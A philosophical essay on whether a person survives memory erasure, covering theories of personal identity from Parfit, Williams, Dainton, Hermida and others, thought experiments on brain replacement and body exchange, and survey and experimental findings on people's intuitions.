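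Parfit's verdict on erasure is less clear. In the lecture defending his new view, he also restated his older criterion. If a future person is psychologically continuous with you because he has enough of your brain, he is you. If he has neither that continuity nor enough of your brain, he is not you. In all other cases, Parfit says, the question of whether he is you has no answer. After an erasure, the woman's brain remains but the psychological continuity does not, so the criterion, taken literally, implies that it is neither true nor false that she has survived. Parfit would add that there is nothing left to find out, since we already know what happened to her brain and her memories.

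McMahan also thinks that we are the thinking parts of animals, but he concludes that she definitely survives. Believing that we are parts of animals does not settle whether she survives, because that also depends on what keeps the part in existence.

The most obvious objection is that if you are part of your head, you are only a few inches tall and have never had legs. Parfit replies that people say they have been splashed with mud when only their trousers have been. In the same loose way, we can say we are six feet tall because our bodies are.

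It is harder to say which part does the thinking. Parfit imagines a cerebrum that stays conscious by itself and dictates the rest of his unfinished book. But Unger, who uses similar cases, concedes that according to current science the upper brain cannot produce conscious experience without the lower brain. If so, the thinking part must include parts of the lower brain that also keep the body alive, and the person is less clearly distinct from the animal than Parfit suggests.

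### The stream of consciousness

Unger and McMahan both require the same brain to continue. The British philosopher Barry Dainton thinks instead that consciousness itself, or at least the capacity for it, has to continue. Duncan (2019), in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, presents this as a third contender alongside the psychological and biological approaches. The phenomenal approach relies on phenomenal continuity, the way one experience flows into the next. When you listen to a tune, you hear each note as following the one before. A chain of such transitions can join this morning's first experience to tonight's last one, regardless of what you remember of the day.

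*Persistence Without Personhood* (Gottlieb, 2021) describes two imaginary machines that Dainton and Tim Bayne use to separate continuity of consciousness from ordinary psychological continuity. One machine copies a person's memories, beliefs and character into another brain. The other moves a stream of consciousness from one brain to another without interrupting it. If the first machine swaps your psychology with Smith's while each stream stays where it is, you will suddenly seem to remember Smith's life. Dainton and Bayne think you will still be the one having those apparent memories, because your stream has never stopped.

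An erasure should be no worse than this exchange. If the woman stayed awake while the clinic wiped her memories, her experience would continue without a break, and on Dainton's view she would survive. In the mindless case she would not, because both her experience and her capacity for it would end.

However, no patient has an unbroken stream of consciousness, because everyone sometimes sleeps without dreaming. Gottlieb calls the difficulty of explaining how we survive such gaps the bridge problem. Because of this difficulty, Dainton appeals to the capacity for consciousness. A dreamless sleeper has no experiences but could have them, and if the capacity had been active all night, it would have produced a single stream.

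This raises the question of what makes it the same capacity in the morning. If it is the same because the same brain supports it, Dainton's view has nearly the same implications as McMahan's in ordinary cases. If the brain is not needed, as the stream diverter suggests, it is less clear what connects a sleeper's capacity to that of the person who wakes up. For the woman, it could matter how the clinic carried out the erasure. An anaesthetised brain would be conscious if the drug wore off, so it arguably keeps the capacity. If the clinic took apart the circuits that make consciousness possible and then rebuilt them, the capacity would lapse, and the person who woke up might be someone new.

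### The same subject but a different person

Gottlieb assumes that Dainton is right about survival but argues that surviving does not make someone the same person. He uses "person" in Locke's forensic sense, to mean a being who can answer for past actions and has reason to care about its own future. On his view, each of us is essentially a subject of experience, and is a person only while certain other mental capacities are working.

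In Gottlieb's example, John hates Bill and murders him. A machine then wipes out John's whole psychology without interrupting his stream of consciousness. The John who comes out can form new memories and plans, is cheerful and forgiving, and can hardly imagine wanting to kill anyone. Gottlieb holds that he is the same subject as the murderer but a different person, and that nobody should blame him for the murder, even if the murderer arranged the wiping himself.

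Gottlieb supports this with a distinction from Schechtman. When a mother finds a broken lamp, she first works out which child knocked it over. If it was Jane, she still has to decide whether Jane is to blame, since Jane may have had a seizure. Gottlieb compares this with a murderer who had been drugged against his will. That man is at least a candidate for blame, even if he has an excuse. Gottlieb argues that John, after the wiping, is not even a candidate, because nothing in his mind connects him to the murder.

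This goes further than the example supports. Gottlieb himself says that John is the closest reasonable candidate for punishment. The police would have a reason to question him that they would not have to question a stranger, and the most likely explanation is that he did it. It may still be wrong to punish him. But being the same subject seems relevant to who did what, and an erasure would not change that. The position is close to Leibniz's, with a stream of consciousness in place of the soul. It holds that real identity continues but moral identity is in doubt.

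In another of Gottlieb's cases, John dies and wakes up in an afterlife where he has experiences but never forms another belief or desire. He hears a trumpet, for example, but cannot notice, remember, enjoy or report it. John has less of a mental life than the woman has after an erasure, but more than she has in the mindless case. Dainton's condition implies that John survives. Gottlieb agrees, but says that John is no longer a person.

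### Regrowing the cerebrum

Erasure, as defined so far, wipes a brain that stays in place. The philosopher Margarida Hermida considers a case in which most of the brain is lost and then regrown. Axolotls, a kind of salamander, can regrow at least a third of their cerebrum. Hermida imagines that doctors could give people this ability. A car crash damages a woman's entire cerebrum beyond repair but leaves her brainstem and hypothalamus unharmed, so she can breathe and has sleep-wake cycles. She shows no sign of knowing who or where she is. Her parents agree to the treatment, and she grows a new cerebrum. She has to relearn how to walk, talk and read, and becomes a mentally normal adult with no memory of her life before the crash and perhaps a different personality.

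Hermida thinks the patient is the same throughout, because we are essentially sentient organisms, a view she calls sentience animalism. Like Olson, she holds that an animal lasts as long as its life does. But she argues that an animal with a brain like ours stays alive partly by feeling the state of its own body. The brainstem uses signals about breathing, blood pressure and other internal conditions both to regulate the body and to produce a basic feeling of being alive. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio calls this the "proto-self" and thinks the rest of the self is built on it.

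On Hermida's view, the patient is a sentient organism and a person before the crash. Afterwards, she is no longer a person, but she still exists and may feel pain or hunger. She continues to exist while the new cerebrum grows, and becomes a person again once she has learned enough. An ordinary animalist would agree that she survives throughout, but would say so even if the crash had ended all feeling. Hermida would disagree in that case, because she thinks the patient must remain sentient to survive.

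A psychological-continuity theorist would instead say that the patient did not survive the loss of her cerebrum, and that the educated adult is someone new. Unger should agree, because nothing in the patient's brain could support simple reasoning until the new tissue grew. On McMahan's and Dainton's views, the patient also survives if a brainstem without a cerebrum can support consciousness. Otherwise, her capacity for consciousness ended in the crash, and the new cerebrum supports the consciousness of a different person.

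Hermida admits that most neuroscientists would not accept her view of the brainstem. The best evidence for it comes from children born with almost no cerebral cortex, some of whom smile when people talk to them and prefer certain kinds of music. Rats that lose their cortex when very young still play. But a young brain can reorganise itself in ways that an adult brain cannot. Neuroscientists generally expect an adult without a neocortex to become unresponsive, though nobody knows whether such a patient feels anything.

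If Hermida is right, a mindless body is harder to produce than it seemed, because a body with a healthy brainstem would go on feeling something. A patient who breathed unaided for a thousand years would therefore not be mindless. To end all feeling, the clinic would have to disable the brainstem, and Hermida would then say the woman no longer existed. Her view also implies that none of us was ever an embryo too young to feel. She suggests that sentience might begin at about ten weeks, when electrical activity appears in the brainstem, though other estimates put it between 18 and 25 weeks.

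Hermida thinks regrowing the cerebrum would clearly be much better than dying, and takes this as evidence that the patient survives. Lyreskog calls Fenix's recovery "the stuff of nightmares" and takes that as evidence that Fenix does not survive. In both stories, somebody wakes up with new tissue, no memories and a family they don't recognize. Neither reaction is strong evidence while careful philosophers react in opposite ways to almost the same case.

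### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Fenix loses his old tissue gradually and the crash patient loses hers at once. To see how much this matters, suppose that surgeons replace the woman's whole cerebrum with new living tissue and leave her brainstem alone. They might do it in three ways:

- They replace 1% a month, and each new piece takes over the memories and functions of the old one. The work takes a little over eight years.
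- They replace 1% a month, but each new piece is blank. It starts to work before the next operation, but whatever the old piece stored is lost.
- They scan the cerebrum, remove it and immediately put in an exact copy made of new cells.

The table shows whether the woman survives according to each theory. It assumes that consciousness requires a cerebrum, as most neuroscientists believe.

| What has to continue | Bit by bit, contents kept | Bit by bit, contents lost | All at once, exact copy |
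|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, by any reliable cause | Yes | If she learns enough between operations | Yes |
| Psychological continuity, by its normal cause | Yes | If she learns enough between operations | No |
| Core psychology in the same brain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embodied mind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embodied mind, personality, values and relationships | Yes | No | No |
| Capacity for consciousness | Yes | Yes | No |
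| The life of the animal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sentience animalism is missing from the table because that view doesn't fit the assumption about consciousness. If the brainstem can feel by itself, Hermida would answer yes in all three columns.

In the middle column, psychological continuity can hold because the woman loses only a few beliefs and memories in each operation and has a month to acquire new ones, some of them stored in the new tissue. She could therefore survive even if she ended up with nothing she started with. If the surgeons did all hundred operations in an afternoon, she would have no time to learn anything, and she would lose that continuity.

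Only some theorists think it matters what the new pieces are made of. In Unger's example, inorganic parts gradually replace the neurons in Oscar's brain over a year, with hardly any effect on his day-to-day thoughts and feelings. Unger thinks that Oscar survives, even after scientists put the new brain in an inorganic body and nothing biologically alive is left. As Francescotti notes, many people are tempted to say that they would survive this too, which is a difficulty for animalists, who believe that we could not exist without being organisms.

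### Can speed matter in itself?

Five of the seven rows in the table distinguish between an exact copy made all at once and a gradual replacement that keeps everything. Both procedures discard the woman's old tissue and give her a new cerebrum with the same contents, which raises the question of why doing this gradually should save her life.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the speed at which neurons are replaced can't determine whether a person survives. They are discussing mind uploading, which would move a mind from a biological brain to an artificial one, but the argument also applies to replacement with living tissue. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* sets out the argument before replying to it. A surgeon replacing a thousand neurons a second would take about a thousand days to replace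 a whole brain. The surgeon could go slightly faster, and then faster again, until all the neurons were replaced at once. It is hard to believe that the patient would survive at one speed but die at a slightly higher one. It also seems wrong to say that she survives less and less as the speed increases. Wiley and Koene conclude that she survives at every speed or at none, and they think she survives at every speed.

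In *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, Ivar Labukt (2025) uses similar reasoning to reach a much gloomier result. He compares two procedures that each take a tenth of a second. In one, surgeons push a sleeping patient into a tank of acid and build an exact copy in her bed. In the other, they replace her molecules one by one with matching ones and drop the old ones into the acid. Unger thinks the first procedure would destroy all her selfish reasons to care about whoever wakes up, while the second would leave them intact. So for Unger, the size of the pieces matters, but the speed does not. According to Labukt, Unger's account implies that the largest piece that can safely be replaced is below 0.25% of the whole.

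Labukt doubts that any such limit could be so important. Surgeons could replace 99.9% of the body first and the remaining 0.1% afterwards, and this would also be replacement in pieces. He argues that if sudden copying destroys a person's reasons for self-concern, then so do fast molecular replacement and the slow replacement of matter in ordinary metabolism. He suggests that our selfish reasons to care about the future may become much weaker within months and negligible within years. He leaves open whether we would also cease to exist, and claims only that we should take the idea seriously.

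These arguments start from the same claim, that nothing important separates slow replacement from fast, but draw opposite conclusions because one side is more confident that copying preserves what we care about and the other is more confident that it doesn't. But Weber points out that a long series of unimportant differences can add up to an important one. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not, yet some people are bald. So the lack of a sharp boundary between slow and fast replacement does not show that the two are alike.

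Weber also argues that a lasting object has to cause its own later states, which philosophers call immanent causation. This would explain why a tree can survive having all its cells replaced over many years, but we would have a new tree if they were all destroyed and replaced in an instant. The speed of replacement is therefore only a rough sign of whether the old object is causing its later states. If someone gathered the dust of a ruined Michelangelo statue and shaped it exactly as before, the result would be a replica, because the sculptor's work and not the old statue would explain its form. When surgeons replace a brain slowly, the old tissue works with each new piece and helps determine what it does, whereas the machine does this when they copy a scan.

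Suppose the surgeons freeze the woman's brain and spend ten years replacing it from a scan, with no piece working until the end. This is slower than the monthly operations, but the old tissue never affects the new, so on Weber's account it should be no better than copying everything at once. Replacing the brain in pieces of 0.25% within Unger's tenth of a second would leave a quarter of a millisecond for each of the 400 pieces. A single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so the old tissue would have almost no chance to influence the new. If Weber is right, Unger should have been more worried about that procedure, however small the pieces were.

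Weber's account also helps with blank tissue. If the woman's brain stays active for eight years while new cells grow into it, her old tissue helps connect the new tissue and get it working, which is a good reason to call it the same brain at the end. But the old tissue does not pass on her Portuguese or her memory of her wedding, so losing them slowly will not reassure someone who thinks they have to continue.

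## Why does the answer change when the same case is retold?

Hermida and Lyreskog reacted in opposite ways to almost the same patient, but a single reader can also have both reactions. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), the English philosopher Bernard Williams described one imaginary experiment twice. The first description suggests that people go where their memories and character go, and the second suggests that they stay with their bodies.

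### Two people seem to exchange bodies

In the experiment, a machine extracts the information stored in the brains of two people, A and B, and puts each person's information into the other's brain. Williams thinks this could transfer real memories. Suppose doctors stored the information from a man's brain in a device while they repaired or even renewed the brain, and then put it back. Williams says it would be an exaggeration to insist that the man could not have his old memories. A clinic that renewed brains this way would therefore not erase its patients.

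Williams calls whoever has A's old body after the experiment the "A-body-person" and whoever has B's old body the "B-body-person", to avoid assuming which of them is A and which is B. Before the experiment, A and B learn that one of these people will get $100,000 and that the experimenter will torture the other. Each has to say, on purely selfish grounds, who should get the money and who should be tortured.

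Suppose A wants the money to go to the B-body-person, and B wants it to go to the A-body-person. The experimenter gives the money to the A-body-person and tortures the B-body-person. The B-body-person, who has A's memories, complains that he asked for the opposite because he didn't want to be tortured. The A-body-person, who has B's memories, is pleased with the money and with his own good judgement. It seems that A and B have changed bodies, and that A chose wisely but was unlucky.

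Other choices lead to the same conclusion. If both had asked for the B-body-person to get the money, the A-body-person would remember making that choice and admit that it was a mistake. Williams also supposes that A suffers from anxiety and B from terrible memories, and that each hopes to lose his problem by receiving the other's mind. Afterwards, the A-body-person says he never had the anxiety, but is disappointed that he still has his terrible memories. It seems rational, then, to identify yourself with your memories and character, not your body.

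A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) suggests why such remarks might count as evidence. If someone's claims about his past mental life are true of A's, that is some reason to think he is A, but not a strong one, because a person who had merely received a copy of A's memories would make the same claims.

### A threat of torture

In the second description, a man who has you in his power tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. You are frightened. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this conversation. That is no comfort, because you can still suffer something you have forgotten was coming. Next he says you will remember nothing of your life. But you could wake up after an accident in great pain and with complete amnesia, and you would not want that either.

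Then he says you will have false memories. You could also go mad and think you were George IV, and expecting that would only add to your fear of the torture. Finally, he says he will copy the false memories from the brain of someone now living, so they will fit that person's life. Williams sees no reason why this should make you less afraid.

Williams thinks the fear rests on the simple principle that no psychological state can prevent you from feeling physical pain, except one, such as unconsciousness, that rules out feeling pain at all. Many other fears depend on your character. If you are terrified of heights and learn that you will be on a mountain tomorrow, you have reason to be afraid, but much less if someone will cure your terror first. Williams chose torture because how bad it is depends hardly at all on what the victim believes or is like.

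To compare the two descriptions, he sets out six versions of what might happen to A. In each, A knows everything beforehand, and torture follows:

1. The experimenters give A total amnesia.
2. They give him amnesia and also change his character.
3. They change his character and give him false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. They choose a character and memories that fit a real person, B.
5. They copy these from B's brain and leave B as he was.
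6. They copy them from B's brain and also put A's memories and character into B's.

The last version is the exchange of bodies again. A plainly has reason to fear pain that will follow total amnesia, and it is hard to see why a change of character should remove that reason. If he can also fear pain that will follow his acquiring invented memories, it shouldn't matter that the memories fit B or come from B's brain. The last version adds only something that happens to B, and Williams asks why that should stop A from being afraid.

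The A-body-person is exactly the same in the last two versions. This is a problem for one possible answer, that A returns in the last version as the B-body-person and should now be concerned about him. If the A-body-person is not A in that last version, the exchange, then he is also not A when the experimenters leave B alone, and A does not exist in that version. Someone who accepts this has to say where in the list A stopped existing, and few people would say it was at total amnesia.

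Parfit retells the threat so that the changes happen during the pain. A surgeon flips one switch to remove the patient's memories, another to make him believe he is Napoleon, and a third to give him Napoleon's character. The patient might be in too much pain to notice any of this. It is hard to believe that he would stop existing halfway through the pain and that someone else would feel the rest. A critic could point out that short-term memories still connect each moment to the next, so Parfit adds a moment of unconsciousness after the memories are removed to break this chain of memory.

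Not everybody feels the fear the argument relies on. Joel Marks, in *From Here to There*, says he would dread being thrown into boiling oil even if he would lose all his memories first. But he knows that other people don't share this intuition, and adds that an intuition is not a proof.

### Two doctors at the clinic

The same two descriptions fit the erasure case. Suppose that renewal is followed by a week of severe pain, which the patient can prevent by buying an expensive drug beforehand. One doctor tells her, "We will renew your body, and someone else will wake up in it." Another says, "We will renew you, and you will remember nothing." Both are describing the same treatment, but buying the drug is charity towards a stranger if she believes the first doctor and ordinary prudence if she believes the second.

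The second doctor could describe the treatment to her in stages. She will forget agreeing to it, then her wedding and everything else that has happened to her, as in the amnesia case. Next she will lose her impatience, her Portuguese and her ability to play the cello. A body without language or beliefs can still feel pain, so the pain will be just as bad after each loss. If she should buy the drug before amnesia, it is hard to find a further loss that would remove her selfish reasons for buying it.

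Williams's experiment supports the first doctor's description less than it may seem to. It is natural to say that A has left his body because someone in another body seems to be A. After an erasure, nobody wakes up elsewhere remembering Lisbon, so neither the exchange nor a brain transplant settles whether the woman survives. The first doctor could still be right, but needs a separate argument that no one can survive without psychological continuity.

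In the mindless case, there is no pain to fear, because the body will never feel any. This follows from the exception in Williams's principle. The absence of pain doesn't show that the woman no longer exists, since a person under anaesthetic also feels no pain but still exists.

### What the word "you" assumes

An obvious objection to the threat is that the man keeps saying "you", which he has no right to do if A will no longer exist by the time of the torture. Williams accepts that the man's wording is not neutral, but doubts that it ought to be. A seems able to follow what the man predicts for him at every stage, so a critic needs to show where A goes wrong.

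Dilip Ninan, in *Williams on the Self and the Future* (2021), thinks that listeners too easily accept whoever a story calls "you", and shows this with a threat that Williams did not consider. The man says he will torture you tomorrow, but that your memories and character will be intact. You will wake up in an unfamiliar body with a different brain, while the person who has that body now will wake up in yours and get a reward. This isn't comforting either. The procedure is the same as in Williams's version, except that you now imagine leaving your body instead of staying in it, and both stories seem to make sense.

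If both are really possible, then the facts about bodies, brains and minds do not settle who is who. Philosophers call this the simple view of personal identity. Ninan concludes that imagining the experiment from the inside supports the simple view, whereas Williams thought it supported the view that a person stays with their body. Ninan does not claim that the simple view is true. Being able to imagine something easily is some evidence that it could happen, but further evidence can outweigh it.

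Another, less dramatic explanation is that people imagining their own futures accept whatever the storyteller assumes about who they will be. The woman at the clinic can imagine waking up with no memories, and she can also imagine a stranger waking up in her body with none. Since she can imagine both, she can't use her imagination to decide which doctor is right. This weakens the second doctor's case, but it doesn't restore the first doctor's, because saying "someone else" assumes an answer just as much as saying "you" does.

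### Is fear evidence of identity?

Unger turned this kind of fear into a test. Suppose a surgeon needlessly replaces your heart with a plastic pump. You would accept considerable pain before the operation, for purely selfish reasons, to spare the person who comes out of it far worse pain. Unger takes this to show that you believe you will be that person.

He then imagines surgeons exchanging your brain with that of your exact twin. You would accept pain now to protect the person who will have your brain, but not to protect the one who will have your old body. As a check, he also supposes that you cannot prevent the pain but can choose which of the two will suffer it. He thinks you would spare the one with your brain, even if the other then had to suffer much longer and more severely.

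Unger and Williams describe different exchanges, so their conclusions don't necessarily conflict. Unger's surgeons move the brains, whereas Williams's machine leaves the brains in place and moves only what they store. A keeps his brain in Williams's experiment, so Unger's theory implies that he stays in his own body throughout and should fear the torture.

The test has a serious weakness because it measures beliefs. Unger himself says the choices show who you are as far as you know or believe. The woman will buy the drug if she thinks she will survive erasure and keep her money if she thinks she won't, so in a disputed case her choice can show only what she already thinks.

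Another objection is that you might have selfish concern for someone else. If two people each received half of your brain, you could not be both of them, yet many philosophers think you should care about each as much as you care about yourself tomorrow. You might then accept pain to protect a person who is not you.

Unger replies that even if this is right, concern could stretch only a little way beyond identity, and not to beings with whom we have no substantial mental connection. But the divided-brain case shows at most that we can have this concern for someone who isn't us. To use the test against animalism, Unger needs to show that we must also have it for our own future selves, and Olson denies that he can. An animalist can agree that you would not suffer to protect your old body with your twin's brain in it, and still say that any pain felt in that body would be yours. This position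 is coherent, though it is hard to accept that someone's own future agony might give him no selfish reason to prevent it.

### Small steps and Parfit's spectra

Steps in the threat that each seem harmless may add up to a large change, just as losing one hair at a time eventually leaves someone bald. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare question whether this is the flaw in Williams's argument, because none of his cases seems borderline. His steps are also large, since the first is total amnesia, and people still fear the pain that follows it.

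Parfit rewrote the argument with much smaller steps. He imagined three long series of possible operations, which he called spectra. Each operation differs only slightly from the next.

| Spectrum | What the surgeons change | Who wakes up at the far end |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | A few more memories and traits each time, in the same brain | Someone just like Napoleon in mind |
| Physical | A few more cells each time, for exact duplicates | Someone with your mind and an entirely new brain and body |
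| Combined | A few more cells each time, for different ones | A replica of Greta Garbo at the age of thirty |

In the Psychological Spectrum, it is hard to believe that you would survive one operation but not the next if the only difference were losing one or two more memories and becoming slightly more bad-tempered. If no such difference can matter, you would survive even at the far end, so psychological continuity is unnecessary. The same reasoning leads to the opposite result in the Physical Spectrum. If you would survive having 1% of your cells replaced, and no slightly higher percentage could make the difference, you would survive having them all replaced at once, so physical continuity is unnecessary.

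At the far end of the Combined Spectrum, the scientists destroy your brain and body and make a copy of Garbo out of new matter. She has no connection to you, and Parfit says nothing could be clearer than that she would not be you. So small steps can lead from a person who is you to one who isn't. This rules out the reasoning someone might use to accept both results and say that either kind of continuity is enough for survival.

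One remaining explanation is that the spectrum has a sharp boundary, where replacing a few more cells and changing one more trait would make the difference between life and death. No experiment could find this boundary, because if surgeons replaced half your cells with duplicates, whoever woke up would believe they were you whether or not it was true. The other explanation, which Parfit accepts, is that in the middle of the spectrum there is no answer to whether the resulting person is you.

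Parfit points to much evidence that the mind depends on the brain and that psychological connections can weaken by degrees. If memory and character depended instead on an immaterial soul that was either present or absent, replacing a few more cells would at some point suddenly change the whole mind, and surgeons could discover where that sharp boundary lay.

Parfit's position, which he calls reductionism, is that a person's continued existence just consists in physical and psychological continuity. Once you know how many of your cells and memories will remain, you know everything about what will happen. Whether the person who wakes up will be you is then an "empty question", because "you" and "someone very like you" are two descriptions of one outcome. Philosophers could draw a line and call everyone on one side of it "you". But the line would be arbitrary, and it would be irrational to consider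 one operation as good as ordinary survival and the next as bad as death.

The erasure case is not on the Combined Spectrum, because body and mind change together there, while an erasure preserves all physical continuity and removes all psychological continuity. It lies at the far end of the Psychological Spectrum, except that Napoleon's mind does not replace the lost one. Parfit says that reductionists still have to choose between a physical and a psychological criterion, so showing that some questions about survival are empty does not show that this one is. The spectra are more useful for partial erasures, where they support the psychological theorist's claim that borderline cases have no definite answer.

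### Can you expect something that may or may not happen to you?

Before Parfit developed his spectra, Williams considered borderline cases, in which it is undecidable whether the person who will be tortured is A. He objected that this idea might comfort an observer but would be no use to A. If A knows that one of five people will be hurt, but not which, his fear is mixed with hope, because it will either be him or not. If he knows that something horrible will happen to him, but not what, he can still fear it. Neither attitude fits a borderline case. If A imagines what the torture will be like for him, he has assumed that he will be there, and if he refuses to imagine it, he seems to have assumed that he won't.

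Williams resists the suggestion that A should feel something in between, as someone might about a treasured object that had changed so much that it was unclear whether it was still the same one. The object was always distinct from its owner, he replies, whereas A needs to know whether the pain will be his own, and A cannot expect half-hearted pain. Williams is even less willing to let people settle the matter by convention. Lawyers may have to decide who owns a piece of property, but a similar decision about who A is could not give him a reason to stop being afraid.

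Parfit, in *The unimportance of identity*, agrees that we naturally think there must be an answer and that it must be all or nothing. He says we discover this belief when we imagine such operations happening to ourselves. But our having the belief doesn't show that it is true. Williams's objection shows that it is very hard to imagine one's own future being indeterminate, but Parfit can accept this and say that we expect a definite answer even if the facts don't provide one.

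The woman still has to decide whether to buy the drug. Another philosopher, J. Robert G. Williams, discusses in *Decision making under indeterminacy* how someone might act when there is no fact to discover. She could remain uncertain but keep her choices consistent over time. For example, if she bought the drug because she might be the one who wakes up, she should not then give away all her savings because she might not be. Alternatively, she could make up her mind, even on arbitrary grounds. Both proposals would help her act, but neither would settle how she should feel while she waited for the treatment.

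### What can imaginary cases prove?

Some philosophers think cases like these are too strange to prove anything. W. V. Quine, an American philosopher, doubted that our words for persons have any logical force in circumstances for which nobody has ever needed them. Unger thinks such general pessimism is unjustified, but agrees that reactions to cases often create confusion. People want to seem consistent, so they tend to respond to a story as they responded to a similar one just before it. Each version in Williams's list is very similar to the last, and readers who feel afraid at the start may stay afraid partly for this reason.

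Williams's two stories also differ in several ways. One uses neutral labels and describes both people, while the other uses "you", hardly mentions B, and reveals the changes in stages. Any of these differences might explain why readers change their minds. Experimenters have since presented versions of the stories to members of the public.

According to Ninan, Carol Rovane and Tamar Szabó Gendler argue that the conflict shows our judgements about these cases to be unreliable. Theodore Sider argues instead that there is no fact about whether survival depends on the mind or the body. If the woman's judgement is merely unreliable, one of the doctors may still be right, but if there is no such fact, neither is.

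Williams leaned slightly towards the body. He thought the exchange was convincing only because the experimenter had made it so neat. The experimenter could just as easily have left B alone, or produced two people with A's memories, and then nobody would have known what to say. No ghostly person really moves between the bodies. The principle that we can fear future pain, whatever happens to our minds beforehand, seemed straightforward by comparison, and Williams wanted somebody to show what was wrong with it. Until then, he suggested, A should choose for the B-body-person to suffer the pain, though he admitted this would be risky.

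Even if Williams was right, we cannot tell from the fear what kind of physical continuity we need. A keeps the same brain, body and animal life throughout the experiment, as does the woman throughout her erasure. Olson could say that she should buy the drug because the same animal will be in pain, and McMahan could say that she should buy it because the same brain will still be capable of consciousness. To decide between them, she would need to consider a treatment that separated the brain from the animal, and people's intuitions about such treatments also conflict.

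## What do people judge when memory is lost?

Philosophers often support a theory of survival by saying how people would react to a story. Locke thought everyone could see that the prince would be the same person in the cobbler's body, and Williams thought fear was the natural response to the threat of torture. Researchers have since tested such claims by asking hundreds of people at a time about the stories. The results matter for any argument that relies on what people would say, though a majority could be wrong about whether the woman survives her renewal.

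### A survey of philosophers

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One question asked which view of personal identity they accepted or leaned towards. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the answers of the 1,615 who responded to it:

| View | Chose it, alone or with another | Chose only this |
|---|---|---|
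| Psychological | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Biological | 19.1% | 15.6% |
| Further-fact | 14.9% | 13.4% |
| Other | 31.6% | – |

On the further-fact view, survival is something beyond physical and psychological continuity, such as the continued existence of a soul. The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one view.

The psychological view is the most popular, but fewer than half of the respondents chose it. The survey did not ask about erasure, so the answers are only a rough guide to what respondents would say about it. For example, it isn't obvious which option McMahan should choose, and philosophers who agree with him that the woman survives may have chosen different options.

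Two other questions were about copying a mind. In the first, a teletransporter rebuilds a traveller from new matter, and 35.2% said the traveller would survive while 40.1% said they would die. In the second, a digital emulation replaces the brain, and 27.5% chose survival while 54.2% chose death. More philosophers accepted the psychological view than thought the traveller would survive, so at least some who accepted that view did not say that a copied mind was enough. They may hold something like the narrow version of Parfit's criterion, which requires the person's own brain.

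In the same survey, 1,113 philosophers answered a question about whether they would choose immortality. Of these, 44.9% said yes, 41.3% said no and 13.8% gave some other answer. The question did not specify whether an immortal person would keep any memories, so we can't infer how many would accept a renewal that erased them.

### Transplanted brains and painful injections

In 2005, the psychologists Blok, Newman and Rips gave participants a story about Jim, who needs a brain transplant after a car accident. In one version his mind is unchanged afterwards, and in another he has lost his memories. Participants were more likely to deny that the patient was still Jim if he had lost his memories than if only his brain tissue had changed, as Strohminger and Nichols (2014) report in *The essential moral self*.

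Tierney, Howard and colleagues describe a related 2007 experiment in *How Many of Us are There?* In it, Jack's brain ends up inside a robot, and participants tended to say the result was still Jack only if the brain had kept his memories. This seems to count against McMahan and Unger, who think that having the same brain is enough to be the same person if it can still support the right basic capacities. But Jack has lost his body as well as his memories. The woman at the clinic keeps her body, so people might be more willing to say she is still there.

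Nichols and Bruno tested Williams's ideas directly in 2010. They first asked participants what a future person would need to be the same person as them. Over 70% mentioned something psychological, such as memory or personality. Over 80% then disagreed with the statement that a future person "doesn't need to have any of your memories" to be you.

Participants also imagined that they were about to have an operation that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality traits. Afterwards, doctors would have to give a series of painful injections. Participants overwhelmingly agreed with the statement "you will feel the pain".

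These answers conflict. If nobody without your memories could be you, you cannot be the one who feels the injections. Tierney and colleagues, who include Nichols, conclude that people think of themselves in two ways. In one, the self is a collection of traits. The other comes from episodic memory and imagining the future, and has little to do with traits. People who remember a childhood birthday or imagine a future injection don't first check whether that past or future person has the same personality.

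To change what people believed about their own stability, researchers had some participants read that a person's core characteristics change radically around the end of college, and others read that they hardly change at all. Participants then imagined that they had cheated in an exam, and said how much punishment they would deserve if someone found out now. Those who had read about radical change thought they deserved less punishment if the cheating was a year old, but the passage made no difference if it was a week old. In another experiment, 132 participants imagined having root canal treatment in a week or a year, and the passage had no significant effect on how anxious they felt.

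The pattern fits the idea of two conceptions, but the root canal result is weak support for it. A small experiment can easily miss an effect, and a change in personality after college is much milder than an operation that removes every memory. The story about the injections could also lead readers to make the mistake Ninan warned of, because the patient is "you" both before and after the operation.

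Memory may also affect what people count as part of their own lives. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* asked people why they preferred ten hours of pain that they would never remember. A substantial proportion chose the explanation that if they couldn't remember the pain, then "in some sense" it hadn't happened to them. This answer is hard to interpret because the phrase "in some sense" allows someone to choose it and still believe that they were the one in pain.

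### Is moral character more important than memory?

Strohminger and Nichols suspected that earlier researchers had paid too much attention to memory. They gave 148 Americans a story in which surgeons replace the damaged parts of Jim's brain with specially grown tissue. Each participant read one of five endings and rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

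The average was 2.3 when Jim thought and acted as before, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience. The midpoint of the scale was 4, so after amnesia participants still leaned slightly towards saying that he was Jim. This ending is very close to the amnesia case, because in the story Jim thinks and acts as he did before, apart from losing his memories.

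In a second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed only one trait. They rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (completely different). Moral traits averaged 60.7%, personality traits 51.8% and memories 39.2%. Scores for memories varied widely. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53.4%, while forgetting one's journeys to work scored 21.7%. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69.0%, compared with 18.9% for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols infer that people care about memories largely because of the relationships they support. By these standards, the woman's wedding would matter much more than most of what she forgets.

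Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2015) found a larger role for memory. Their participants thought changes to memories and widely shared moral beliefs, such as beliefs about murder, would alter identity more than changes to preferences or controversial moral beliefs. The more participants expected a change to affect their relationships, the more they thought it would change who they were.

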